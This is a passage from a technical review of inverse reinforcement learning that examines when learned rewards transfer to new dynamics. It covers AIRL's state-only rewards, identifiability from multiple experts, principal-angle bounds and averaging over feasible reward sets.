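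In such a world the agent can jump from any state to any other. A 30-by-30 maze also has 900 states, but a step reaches at most five of them, so every row of its matrix has at least 895 zeros. The proof allows this many zeros in only a few rows, to represent obstacles, so it does not cover mazes or any other world where the agent can move only to nearby states.

### The wall and the legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 in the others. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, but when the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped version. Although the dynamics were random, they left little ambiguity in the state-only reward. For f to have the same expected value under all four actions in each of the 16 states, it must satisfy 48 equations in 16 unknowns, and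 normally only a constant f does.

In the continuous maze, a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The way round was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right at test time. In the other transfer test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In each case they trained a new policy on the learned reward in the altered environment. The table gives average true rewards over five runs.

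| What moved to the new environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, copied unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The unrestricted AIRL reward did slightly worse than the copied policy, as we would expect of a reward that restates the policy, and the point trained on it headed towards the route that the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the original ant ran sideways. But the disabled ant earned only 41 per cent as much as one trained on the true reward.

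GAN-GCL is a version of guided cost learning whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories. It failed even with a state-only reward, apparently because it had not learned the original tasks. The theorem assumes a reward that reproduces the expert's policy, so restricting the reward to states doesn't help unless the learner has found such a reward.

For the continuous tasks, g was also restricted to a weighted sum of its inputs, and only h was a neural network. A weighted sum is enough to reward an ant for forward speed if speed is one of the state inputs. The simple form of g may therefore have contributed to the good transfer, along with leaving out the actions.

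### The price on Half-Cheetah

If the expert cares about actions, a state-only reward underfits. Suppose a runner settles at 10 kilometres an hour because going faster isn't worth the effort. A state-only reward can fit this behaviour only by penalising higher speeds. On a downhill path, where going faster takes no extra effort, the runner would speed up, but an agent with the learned reward would brake.

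Fu and colleagues also compared the two forms of AIRL without any transfer, scoring the policy trained alongside the reward.

| Task | Random policy | Expert | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 1,537.9 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 |
| Half-Cheetah | −988.4 | 1,811.2 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 |

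The state-only version did worse than the unrestricted version on every task, but the difference was large only on Half-Cheetah. There the unrestricted version matched the expert, while the state-only version's score was 67 per cent of the way from the random policy's to the expert's.

Fu and colleagues give no reason for this. Under the standard settings, the penalty for actions can't by itself explain the gap of 948 between the two versions. The standard Half-Cheetah reward is forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared motor commands. With six commands, each between −1 and 1, and 1,000 steps per episode, two robots' total penalties can differ by at most 600. The penalty could still do harm indirectly, by distorting the learned reward in the same way as the runner's.

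Chance may also have contributed to the gap between the two versions. The *Benchmark Summary* for imitation, an open-source library of imitation-learning algorithms, lists ten AIRL runs on a version of Half-Cheetah. They averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.41, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The gap is 0.34 on this scale. If Fu and colleagues' runs varied as much, two averages of five runs would differ by at least that amount by chance about one time in five. One could settle the matter by removing the action cost from the true reward, training a new expert and running both versions again many times.

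### Keeping the actions and hiding their effects

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, drop the state-only assumption and let the reward depend on the action too. Because shaping depends on where an action leads, they try to keep information about the next state out of the discriminator's input. Their method, DARL, encodes the state and the action with separate networks and gives the discriminator only the two codes. A penalty reduces the mutual information between the codes and the next state, which measures how much knowing the codes helps to predict that state.

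In the two-action world, this penalty would push the codes for a and b together, because knowing the action in s₀ is enough to know the next state. The learner could then no longer store a reward of 0.9 for a. But the penalty would also blur a dislike of a itself, because it applies equally to a dislike of an action and a bonus for its result. On Half-Cheetah, without the penalty, the method learned nothing useful in altered environments, but too strong a penalty removed information that the reward needed.

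Luo and colleagues also address the problem that the reward from the end of training may no longer work for training a new policy from scratch. They saved discriminators throughout a GAIL run on Half-Cheetah and applied them to behaviour of varying quality. The final discriminators gave higher rewards to poor behaviour than to good behaviour, because they had last trained against an already skilled policy. DARL saves a discriminator every five rounds, for 500 rounds, and averages their rewards. Fu and colleagues had noticed the same problem and trained AIRL's discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds, but Luo and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be enough.

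To test transfer, they trained new policies on the frozen rewards while gravity varied between about half and nearly twice its normal strength. They then counted how often a policy update was an improvement under both the learned and true rewards, or under neither.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
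| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

Random guessing would agree half the time, so neither form of AIRL gave much guidance. The state-only form was better on three robots and clearly worse on Half-Cheetah, which makes it less likely that the gap in Fu and colleagues' results was pure chance. Policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and learned faster.

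The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the reward depend on actions, because DARL averages many discriminators while the AIRL rewards came only from the last one. Averaging helped, since DARL generally improved when it saved discriminators more often. A fairer comparison would apply the same averaging to a state-only reward.

### The algorithm that trains the policy

Fu and colleagues trained AIRL's policy with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. Later researchers often replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs fewer interactions with the environment, and found that the resulting rewards transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues argue in their *Rethinking* paper that SAC causes the poor transfer.

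They ran five transfer tests, each with five random seeds. Two repeated Fu and colleagues' maze and disabled ant tests, two used mazes with more walls, and one doubled the length of the ant's legs. They used either PPO or SAC to learn the reward with AIRL, then either PPO or SAC to train a new policy on that reward. Learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC worked best across the tests and came close to training on the true reward. Using PPO for both also did well in the original maze. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Rewards saved at five random points late in training worked about as well as the final one, so the good results did not depend on exactly when training stopped.

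The explanation is less secure than the result. SAC adds a bonus for randomness, with weight α, to whatever reward it receives. If it nevertheless ends up with the expert's policy, Zhang and colleagues show that the learned reward must contain the extra term

γα E[log π(a′|s′)],

which depends on how the expert acts in the next state and therefore on the old dynamics. But the proof assumes an expert who places no value on randomness. It describes a mismatch between the expert and the observer's behavioural model, like a wrong discount factor, and an expert who fitted SAC's model would not cause it. AIRL's reward for the policy, f − log π, also contains one bonus for randomness already, so even PPO is not free of it and SAC adds a second.

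In the random-matrix paper, Zhang and colleagues offer a different reason. SAC learns from old experience as well as new, and they argue that correcting for this, by multiplying each update by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's, makes the updates too variable for accurate reward learning. Standard SAC doesn't use these ratios, so their explanation may not apply. The experiments do show that a poor transfer score for AIRL can come from the optimiser instead of the reward class.

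### Repeating the tests in 2025 and 2026

*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) repeats both of Fu and colleagues' transfer tests and adds a Half-Cheetah running either into a wind of 5 metres per second or under Martian gravity. It compares AIRL with a new method, TRIRL, which aims to keep the reward and the policy matched throughout training.

In each round, TRIRL estimates how much more often the expert visits each state and action than the policy does, and moves the reward a step of size ε in that direction. It then improves the policy while keeping it within a fixed distance of the old one. The new policy is usually not the best one for the new reward, but Diwan and colleagues prove that it is the best one for a reward moved by a smaller step, ε/(1 + η), where η measures how strongly the distance limit constrained the policy. With ε = 0.5 and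 η = 4, the smaller step is 0.1. TRIRL keeps the reward with the smaller step and starts the next round from it. In theory, a new policy can therefore learn from the finished reward without the help of earlier versions, though with neural networks this holds only approximately.

The table gives normalised scores. The fresh policies trained on frozen rewards, from new random seeds.

| Task | Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | Fresh policy, same environment | Fresh policy, altered environment |
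|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, flipped | AIRL | 0.45 ± 0.12 | 0.35 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.64 |
| | TRIRL | 1.03 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.001 |
| Ant, front legs disabled | AIRL | 0.59 ± 0.25 | 0.10 ± 0.13 | 0.42 ± 0.25 |
| | TRIRL | 0.91 ± 0.17 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.89 ± 0.12 |
| Half-Cheetah, wind | AIRL | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.08 ± 0.28 | 0.16 ± 0.25 |
| | TRIRL | 0.83 ± 0.19 | 0.70 ± 0.24 | 0.63 ± 0.29 |
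| Half-Cheetah, Mars | AIRL | (as above) | (as above) | −0.10 ± 0.06 |
| | TRIRL | (as above) | (as above) | 0.30 ± 0.13 |

AIRL's near-perfect transfer in the maze did not recur. Only a fraction of its runs learned anything useful, which fits the very wide spread of its maze scores. But AIRL was already doing badly in training, so these results are mostly evidence that it is hard to train. They don't contradict the theorem about state-only rewards or compare the state-only and unrestricted forms. Both methods also scored higher on the disabled ant than on the original, so scores from different environments probably can't be compared.

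Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that TRIRL does not remove the ambiguity between rewards. In the transfer tests, they used a weighted sum of learned features as the reward, so a small reward class may have helped here too.

Even a state-only reward can be specific to one body. An ant's state includes the angles of its leg joints, and a reward that favours the expert's leg positions is little use to an ant that cannot reach them. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) therefore makes the reward depend on a compressed code for the state. One network produces the codes for two robots with different disabled legs, and a separate network for each robot reconstructs its full state from the code. This is meant to make the code keep what the robots share, such as the movement of the torso, and leave the rest to the reconstruction networks.

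They learned a reward from two ants, each with a different pair of legs disabled, then used it to train new policies for ants with other pairs disabled. These policies earned 87 to 88 per cent of the expert's true reward, compared with 61 to 62 per cent for a version of AIRL extended to several training environments. On Half-Cheetah, they learned the reward with the front leg disabled in one environment and the rear leg in the other, then trained new policies with both legs working. The figures there were 91 and 58 per cent.

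Gui and Doshi attribute the improvement to codes that differ less between robots than the full states do. After encoding, the distance between the states experts visited on a source ant and those they visited on a target ant fell from 2.82 to 0.71. This is weak evidence by itself, because a network can shrink every distance just by producing smaller numbers. The results on new bodies are more convincing. However, when Gui and Doshi moved a reward from a robot that feeds a person to one that scratches an itch, they had to manually add a bonus for reaching the new target.

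## Watching the expert under two different dynamics

The alternative to a state-only reward is to keep the wider reward class and watch experts pursue the same goal under different dynamics. In the world with the swapped actions, an observer who watches only before the swap cannot distinguish the true reward from the shaped one that gives 0.9 for action a. If she also watches after the swap, she sees the expert take b 71 per cent of the time. Under the shaped reward, the expert would still prefer a, so she can reject it.

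### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what a single environment leaves open. Their expert follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, with a bonus for randomness of weight λ. (Researchers call such an expert *entropy-regularised*.) The observer knows the dynamics, γ, λ and the expert's exact policy π. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward explains the policy and makes v the long-run value of each state:

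r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

With λ = 1 and v = 0 everywhere, this reward is the logarithm of the policy, which only restates what the expert does. Setting v to the long-run values under the true reward gives the true reward instead. The expert's behaviour fits every choice of v equally well.

Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, with the next state's potential averaged over the dynamics. A 6-by-6 grid with four actions has 144 rewards to find. The policy gives three independent probabilities per state, or 108 in all, which leaves 36 free choices, one for each state.

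Rewards that also depend on the next state are even less certain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the additional ambiguity, which the slippery grid illustrates. This ambiguity also leaves the rewards of impossible transitions completely undetermined.

Cao and colleagues compare the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of forecasting models. People change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a model of their old decisions cannot predict the result. A forecaster needs to know people's preferences, which a change in circumstances can help reveal.

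### What two environments leave open

Suppose a second expert has the same reward but acts under different dynamics. A wrong reward is consistent with both experts' behaviour only if its difference from the true reward is a shaping term under both dynamics. A constant is always such a term. If there are no others, the two experts identify the reward up to a constant, which is enough for transfer to any dynamics.

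Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. With a shared discount factor, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

P⁰ and P¹ are the two sets of dynamics, written as matrices that average a function over the next state. E copies each state's value to every action available there. Each column of the combined matrix is the shaping produced by raising one state's potential, under the first dynamics in the left half and the second in the right. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. Both halves can produce a constant, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. If it is lower, some non-constant shaping also fits both experts. Cao and colleagues had already stated an equivalent condition, but in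 a form that is hard to check.

The condition fails on the chequerboard where every move changes colour, because the altered reward from that example fits the expert's behaviour under *any* dynamics with this property. Watching a second expert therefore helps if that expert can stand still, but not if they slip more often and still change colour with every move.

In practice, two quite similar environments can meet the condition. Rolland and colleagues found that it held for two versions of a 10-by-10 grid in which a random step to a neighbouring cell replaced the agent's move 20 per cent of the time in one version and 40 per cent in the other. It also held in all 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions.

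The experts can even share an environment if they discount the future at different, known rates. This works if and only if a single expert would be enough to identify a state-only reward.

### Transfer without full identification

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when the state contains an *exogenous* variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and of the other variables. Suppose the commuter's state includes the weather, which affects the roads but is beyond her influence. Adding 10 to her reward on every sunny day changes the total for all her policies equally, so it doesn't affect what she does in any town.

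This ambiguity does no harm as long as nobody can control the weather, so Rolland and colleagues also give a milder condition for transfer to one particular third environment. Every shaping that the two training environments share must also be a shaping in the third. In terms of ranks,

rank M₁₂ = rank M₁₂₃ − |S|,

where M₁₂ is the matrix from before and M₁₂₃ is its counterpart for all three environments. Put another way, an expert in the third environment would teach the observer nothing new. Two chequerboards where every move changes colour satisfy this condition for a third board of the same kind, but not for a board where the agent can stand still.

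Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates on its own. The model had 400 states, and the two training environments differed in how strongly productivity fluctuated. Full identification needs a rank of 799, but the rank was 552, which leaves 247 free numbers besides the constant. The milder condition still held for a third environment, with fluctuations 15 times as large as in the more volatile training environment, and the learned reward predicted the expert's behaviour there.

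They then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment. With this smaller class of rewards, they could identify the weights exactly from the two experts' behaviour.

### A wrong reward that almost fits

All of these results assume that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, she can find only a reward under which the experts are *nearly* optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward can transfer very badly to new environments, even when the rank condition holds.

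The example has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In the first training world, the agent's next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β.

Suppose the observer learns a reward of −1 in state 1, the exact negative of the true reward. The first expert's actions don't affect where it goes, so it chooses at random under either reward, and the wrong reward fits its behaviour perfectly. In the second world, only one action in one state makes any difference, and that difference is very small if β is small. The table shows how often an agent in state 0 takes action 1 when β = 0.01.

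| World | With the true reward | With its negative |
|---|---|---|
| First training world | 50% | 50% |
| Second training world | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Test world | 79% | 4% |

The rank condition holds for every β above zero, but an observer would need about 200,000 choices from state 0 to tell 50.2 per cent from 49.8 per cent with reasonable confidence. The second expert falls short of the best policy for the negated reward by only about 0.0001.

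In the test world, action 1 leads from state 0 to state 1, action 0 stays put, and state 1 is permanent. An agent with the true reward soon moves to state 1, while one with the negated reward tries to avoid it. Averaged over the two starting states, the second agent loses about 4.81 of the 16.2 available, counting the bonus for randomness. (The paper's formula for the test dynamics puts the choice in state 1 instead, but that would give a loss of about 1.1. The published 4.81 matches the version described here.)

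A second environment is informative about the reward only if it changes the *relative* effects of the actions. The agent spends most of its time in state 0 in one training world and in state 1 in the other, but we can't infer anything about the reward from this difference because it hardly depends on what the agent does.

### Angles between shapings

The rank condition is either met or not, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a measure that varies by degree. A reward with |S||A| entries is a point in an |S||A|-dimensional space, and the shapings under given dynamics form an |S|-dimensional subspace. *Principal angles* describe how two such subspaces are tilted relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on.

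The first angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. The second is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the two-state example, each subspace is a plane, and ignoring constants reduces it to a line. The angle between the two lines is about 0.4 degrees when β = 0.01 and 36 degrees when β = 0.75, its largest possible value.

From each expert, the observer learns that the true reward lies close to a certain line. Only a small region is close to both lines if they cross at a wide angle. If they are almost parallel, they stay close together for a long way, so the negated reward can lie near both even though it is far from the true one.

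Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's first theorem makes this precise. Let θ₂ be the second principal angle between the training dynamics, and suppose each expert falls short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward. The proof has three steps:

1. In each training world, the learned reward is within √(2ε̂/σ) of the true one, apart from shaping. The constant σ is large when changes in the reward show up clearly in behaviour.
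2. Combining the two worlds, it is within √(2ε̂/σ) / sin(θ₂/2) of the true reward, apart from a constant.
3. A reward error of size x costs at most x²/2η in any environment, where η depends on the bonus for randomness.

Together, these steps give

loss under any dynamics ≤ ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

A large second angle therefore protects against any change in the dynamics. Experimenters who can choose the environments in which they watch the expert should pick two that make this angle large.

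The second theorem covers a reward learned from a single expert. If θ_max is the largest principal angle between the training dynamics and the test dynamics, and D is the greatest distance between two rewards in the class, then

loss under the test dynamics ≤ (2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max}.

When the dynamics barely change, θ_max is small, so the second term is also small. More demonstrations can shrink only the first term, because the second comes from shaping that demonstrations from a single environment cannot rule out.

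Skalse and Abate's earlier result, that staying close to the old dynamics gives no protection in the worst case, does not contradict this, because they put no limit on the reward class and D is therefore infinite. Limiting the size of the rewards also limits the harm that shaping can do. The protection covers only a narrow range, though. With 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the paper's estimate of sin θ_max is 45 times the difference between the transition matrices (in the spectral norm). A sine can't exceed 1, so the estimate is uninformative once that difference exceeds about 0.02.

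### The size of the constants

For the usual bonus for randomness, the first theorem becomes

loss ≤ ε̂ × 2H²D|S||A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ) / [ν²λ sin²(θ₂/2)].

H is 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward, and ν is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. In the two-state example with β = 0.75 and rewards between −1 and 1, the multiplier of ε̂ is about 10¹⁹. For the bound to guarantee a loss below 1, the experts would have to be optimal under the learned reward to within about 10⁻¹⁹. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that this is a worst-case guarantee and leave open how far the constants can be improved.

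Most of the multiplier comes from the exponential, which grows as λ falls and the expert becomes more predictable. Halving λ in this example makes the guarantee almost a billion times weaker, because a nearly deterministic expert shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 less than the other. An expert with λ = 1 takes the worse action 27 per cent of the time, while an expert with λ = 0.1 takes it about once in 22,000 choices. If that action is worth 2 less, the figures are 12 per cent and about once in 485 million. An observer of the second expert would need to see an enormous number of choices to tell a small mistake from a larger one.

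A different bonus, based on Tsallis entropy, makes inferior actions less rare and removes the exponential. In the same example, the multiplier falls to about 2 × 10¹³. This helps only if the expert's behaviour matches the Tsallis bonus.

### Two winds on a small grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the role of the angle on a 6-by-6 grid with wind. At each step, the wind pushes the agent one extra cell in its direction with probability β, the wind strength. One expert has a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. They used strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and between 10³ and 10⁶ demonstrations of 100 steps from each expert. For each of ten runs, they drew a new true reward by assigning +1 or −1 at random to ten state-action pairs.

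They then trained policies on the learned rewards in two new environments. One had a full-strength south wind. The other had no wind but shifted the actions round, so that "right" moved the agent down, "down" moved it left and so on.

The second principal angle grew with the wind strength. As the angle grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one and the loss fell in both test environments. The effect was stronger with the shifted actions, which makes sense because a reward that wrongly gives an action a bonus does more harm when that action leads somewhere else. When the angle was small, the learned reward depended heavily on the search's random starting values, as we would expect if many different rewards fit almost equally well.

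More demonstrations also helped, but the method needed a great many. A million demonstrations of 100 steps contain 100 million choices, or about 700,000 for each of the 144 entries in the reward table. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this need to overfitting and suggest replacing their practically unlimited reward class with a smaller one. The simulated experts also followed the same model of randomness that the learner assumed, which real experts would follow less exactly.

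### Fewer demonstrations for the same accuracy

In the 2024 analysis, ε̂ shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that ten times as many are enough for tasks of fixed length, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and some choice of weights fits the expert.

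The improvement comes from the training objective being roughly quadratic near the best weights, so an error of size x in the weights raises it by only about x². With n demonstrations, the estimates of the expert's average feature counts are off by about 1/√n, and so are the learned weights. The expert's shortfall is therefore about 1/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the curvature changes slowly enough near the best weights for this reasoning to hold, and that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model fits the expert, their upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors.

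This result does not make up for a poor choice of environments, because it measures errors in the weights by how much they affect behaviour in the training environment. If almost every toll in the commuter's town is on a bridge, for example, the guarantee allows a large error in how the reward divides the penalty between tolls and bridges. If the bowl is 10,000 times flatter in that direction, the squared error can be 10,000 times as large.

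The 2026 paper also drops the assumption that the agent visits every state with some minimum probability, and it extends the single-expert result to continuous states and actions. Observing the expert in one environment then determines the reward up to shaping, except in places the expert has zero probability of visiting, where the reward could be anything. An entropy-regularised expert gives every action some chance, so these are essentially places that no policy can reach from where the agent starts.

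For example, suppose a river without a bridge cuts off half the commuter's town. The observer can assign any rewards to the far side without affecting the fit. Once a bridge opens, a planner using the learned reward might send the commuter across for no good reason. A second expert helps only if the second environment lets her reach the far side.

### What the observer and the experts must know

The observer needs to know the dynamics to compute the rank or the angles. Small errors matter because random noise can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin based on the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing another rank. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and transition matrices accurate to within 0.01, this value must exceed about 0.025. The dynamics are difficult to estimate from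 the demonstrations alone if the expert rarely takes some actions.

The experts have to know the dynamics too. If the commuter has not heard that a bridge is closed, her route reflects the old dynamics, and an observer who assumes she knows will misread it. This mistake is most likely just after a change, when her behaviour could otherwise be most informative.

The model of the experts' randomness must also be right. If the experts depart from it by ε_mis, ε̂ becomes ε̂ + 4ε_mis in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for two experts. More demonstrations cannot reduce the extra term, and the guarantee's enormous constants multiply it. A wrong λ is still harmless if both experts have the same true λ. But if one expert is more erratic than the other, an observer who assumes the same λ for both will think they have different rewards.

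### A reward that stays the same

Rolland and colleagues suggest that the two experts could be one person watched as her environment changes, such as an investor facing constantly changing markets. But her preferences can change over the same period. If the commuter drives more slowly in winter, she may be responding to ice with the same reward as before, or she may be in less of a hurry.

An observer can sometimes tell from the data that two experts have different rewards. In a world with 100 states and four actions, requiring one reward to explain both experts gives 400 equations in 200 unknown state values. If the experts' rewards differ, these equations usually have no exact solution. With only two actions there are 200 equations, and this check can almost never detect a difference. Even when the experts share a reward, estimated policies never satisfy the equations exactly, so the observer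 must judge whether a mismatch comes from different rewards or from too few demonstrations.

A preference that stays the same can still look different under new dynamics, because the theorems assume that the reward is one number per state and action. A reward for *arriving* in a state causes no trouble, since shaping can turn it into a reward for being there. A toll for crossing from one zone into another is harder to handle. If a commuter's road leads across the boundary half the time in one environment and always in the other, a toll of 5 costs 2.5 on average in the first and 5 in the second. No single number for taking that road is right in both environments, even though the commuter dislikes the toll equally in both.

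## Carrying a reward over from a single environment when several rewards fit

Often, behaviour has been recorded in only one environment. A hospital, for example, may have records only from its own wards. Many rewards then fit the behaviour equally well, and researchers call the set of all of them the *feasible reward set*. Early IRL algorithms each used their own rule to pick one, such as Ng and Russell's preference for small, sparse rewards. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating the whole set first and choosing a reward later, though someone still has to choose one before an agent can plan in a new environment.

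### What one expert's data can settle

Whether a reward fits depends on where every action leads, including actions the expert never takes. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study learning from a fixed dataset, which may not contain this information. They therefore bound the feasible set, the set of all rewards that fit, with an inner set and an outer set. The inner set contains the rewards that fit whatever the unseen dynamics are, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one possibility. Their algorithm, PIRLO, estimates both sets, so it can classify a proposed reward as certainly compatible, certainly incompatible or undecided.

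The inner set, which contains the rewards that are certain to be compatible, is disappointing if the only data come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in this case, in every state the expert visits, each reward in the set gives the expert's action at least as much as any other action.

Suppose the commuter always pays 5 to take a toll road instead of the free side road beside it, because the side road leads into a traffic jam. An observer without a map can't rule out that both roads lead to the same junction, in which case paying the toll would be a mistake. The true reward, −5 for the toll road and 0 for the side road, is therefore not certain to be compatible.

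An observer who accepts only rewards that are certain to fit therefore ends up with one that favours the expert's action at every step, which Lazzati and colleagues compare to behavioural cloning. This limit disappears if the observer knows where the untaken action leads and its consequences differ from those of the expert's action. The side road can then have the higher immediate reward, because the observer can assign the penalty to the traffic jam instead.

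Even estimating the set of rewards that fit is impractical when there are very many states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (*Reward Compatibility*, 2025) therefore grade each reward by how far the expert falls short of the best possible total under it, rather than classifying it as inside or outside the set. These grades are easier to estimate, but many rewards can share the best grade.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

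Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, assume no further data and no restriction on the form of the reward. They consider it too optimistic to pick an arbitrary reward that fits, and instead look for the policy with the lowest *average* regret over the feasible set.

The policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for the average reward, or *centroid*. This is because a policy's total, averaged over the rewards, equals its total under the average reward, and the best achievable total under each reward doesn't depend on which policy we choose.

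The feasible set is unbounded, so the average needs a prior to weight the rewards. The usual prior gives equal weight to all rewards with entries between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can still favour some policies before the learner has seen any behaviour. Suppose the commuter can take the high street straight to the office, or the ring road to a junction with two more roads to the office. If we draw a random reward between −1 and 1 for each of the four roads, with γ = 0.9, the ring road is the better choice in 62 per cent of draws. It is better more often only because it gives her a second choice, and the better of two random rewards is usually positive.

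Their own prior limits the long-run values of states and the advantages of actions, rather than the rewards. Every deterministic policy then has the same weight in the training environment, though not necessarily in the new one. With this prior, the centroid has a simple formula for each model of the expert.

| Assumed expert | Centroid, after rescaling |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others, in states the expert visits |
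| Maximum causal entropy | Logarithm of the action's probability |
| Boltzmann | Logarithm of the action's probability divided by that of the most likely action |

The maximum-causal-entropy result follows from Cao and colleagues' formula, in which every compatible reward is the logarithm of the policy plus a shaping term computed from state values. The prior spreads each state's value evenly on both sides of zero, so the shaping term averages to zero.

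Averaging over the possible shapings, without any information about which is right, leaves a reward that only restates the expert's policy. In the two-action world, the agent therefore still takes action a after the swap and loses the full 0.9.

The centroid for an optimal expert can do better, depending on the discount factor. Suppose an expert in a grid moves right through four cells and stops in the fifth. The centroid gives a reward of 1 for pressing "right" in the first four cells and for staying in the fifth. In unvisited cells, it gives each action 1 divided by the number of actions, which is 0.2 if the agent can move in four directions or stay. Now suppose the arrows are reversed, so that "left" moves the agent right. At γ = 0.95, the best plan is to walk to the fifth cell and stay there, which is worth 16.3. At γ = 0.7, that plan is worth only 0.8, while the agent can get 2.2 by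 pressing "right" in the first cell, which now moves it one cell left, then coming back and repeating this forever.

Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrows in the same way in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid. The centroid's policies closely resembled the policy that best reproduced the expert's frequencies of states and actions. This comparison uses the expert's behaviour, so it doesn't measure how much true reward the method loses.

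The method needs little data when the expert is deterministic, because the estimate is exact once the demonstrations include every state the expert visits. If there are 20 such states and each appears in at least a tenth of the trajectories, 60 trajectories will include them all with 95 per cent probability.

### Guarding against the worst case

A more cautious learner can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (2025), by the same two researchers, proposes judging each choice by how it performs under the least favourable compatible reward.

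If all rewards in the two-action world must lie between −1 and 1, then after the swap action b could be better than action a by up to 2.7 or worse by up to 3.1, depending on which compatible reward is true. A cautious agent that takes action a 53 per cent of the time can lose at most about 1.4, whereas an agent that always takes action a could lose 2.7. Under the true reward, the cautious agent loses 0.48 on average, about half as much as an agent that uses the centroid.

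This rule depends heavily on the limits we put on the rewards. Without limits, every policy's largest possible regret is infinite, because shaping can be as large as we like. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that the cautious policy is generally hard to compute and may be too conservative. If the new dynamics are very close to the old ones, the earlier bound based on principal angles limits the loss for every compatible reward of limited size. The proposal's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower problem of judging which of two given policies is better. It has guarantees on the data and computation it needs, and has been tested in a proof-of-concept experiment.

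Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that, depending on the application, a reward outside the feasible set (the rewards that fit the demonstrations) can work better than an arbitrary one inside it. They give three algorithms for reward transfer based on this idea.

### Setting one action's reward to zero

Economists meet the same ambiguity in *dynamic discrete choice* models, which describe decisions such as when to replace a bus engine. These models have the same equations as maximum-entropy IRL. Economists usually resolve the ambiguity with a *normalisation*, which sets the reward of one "anchor" action, often doing nothing, to zero in every state. This leaves exactly one compatible reward.

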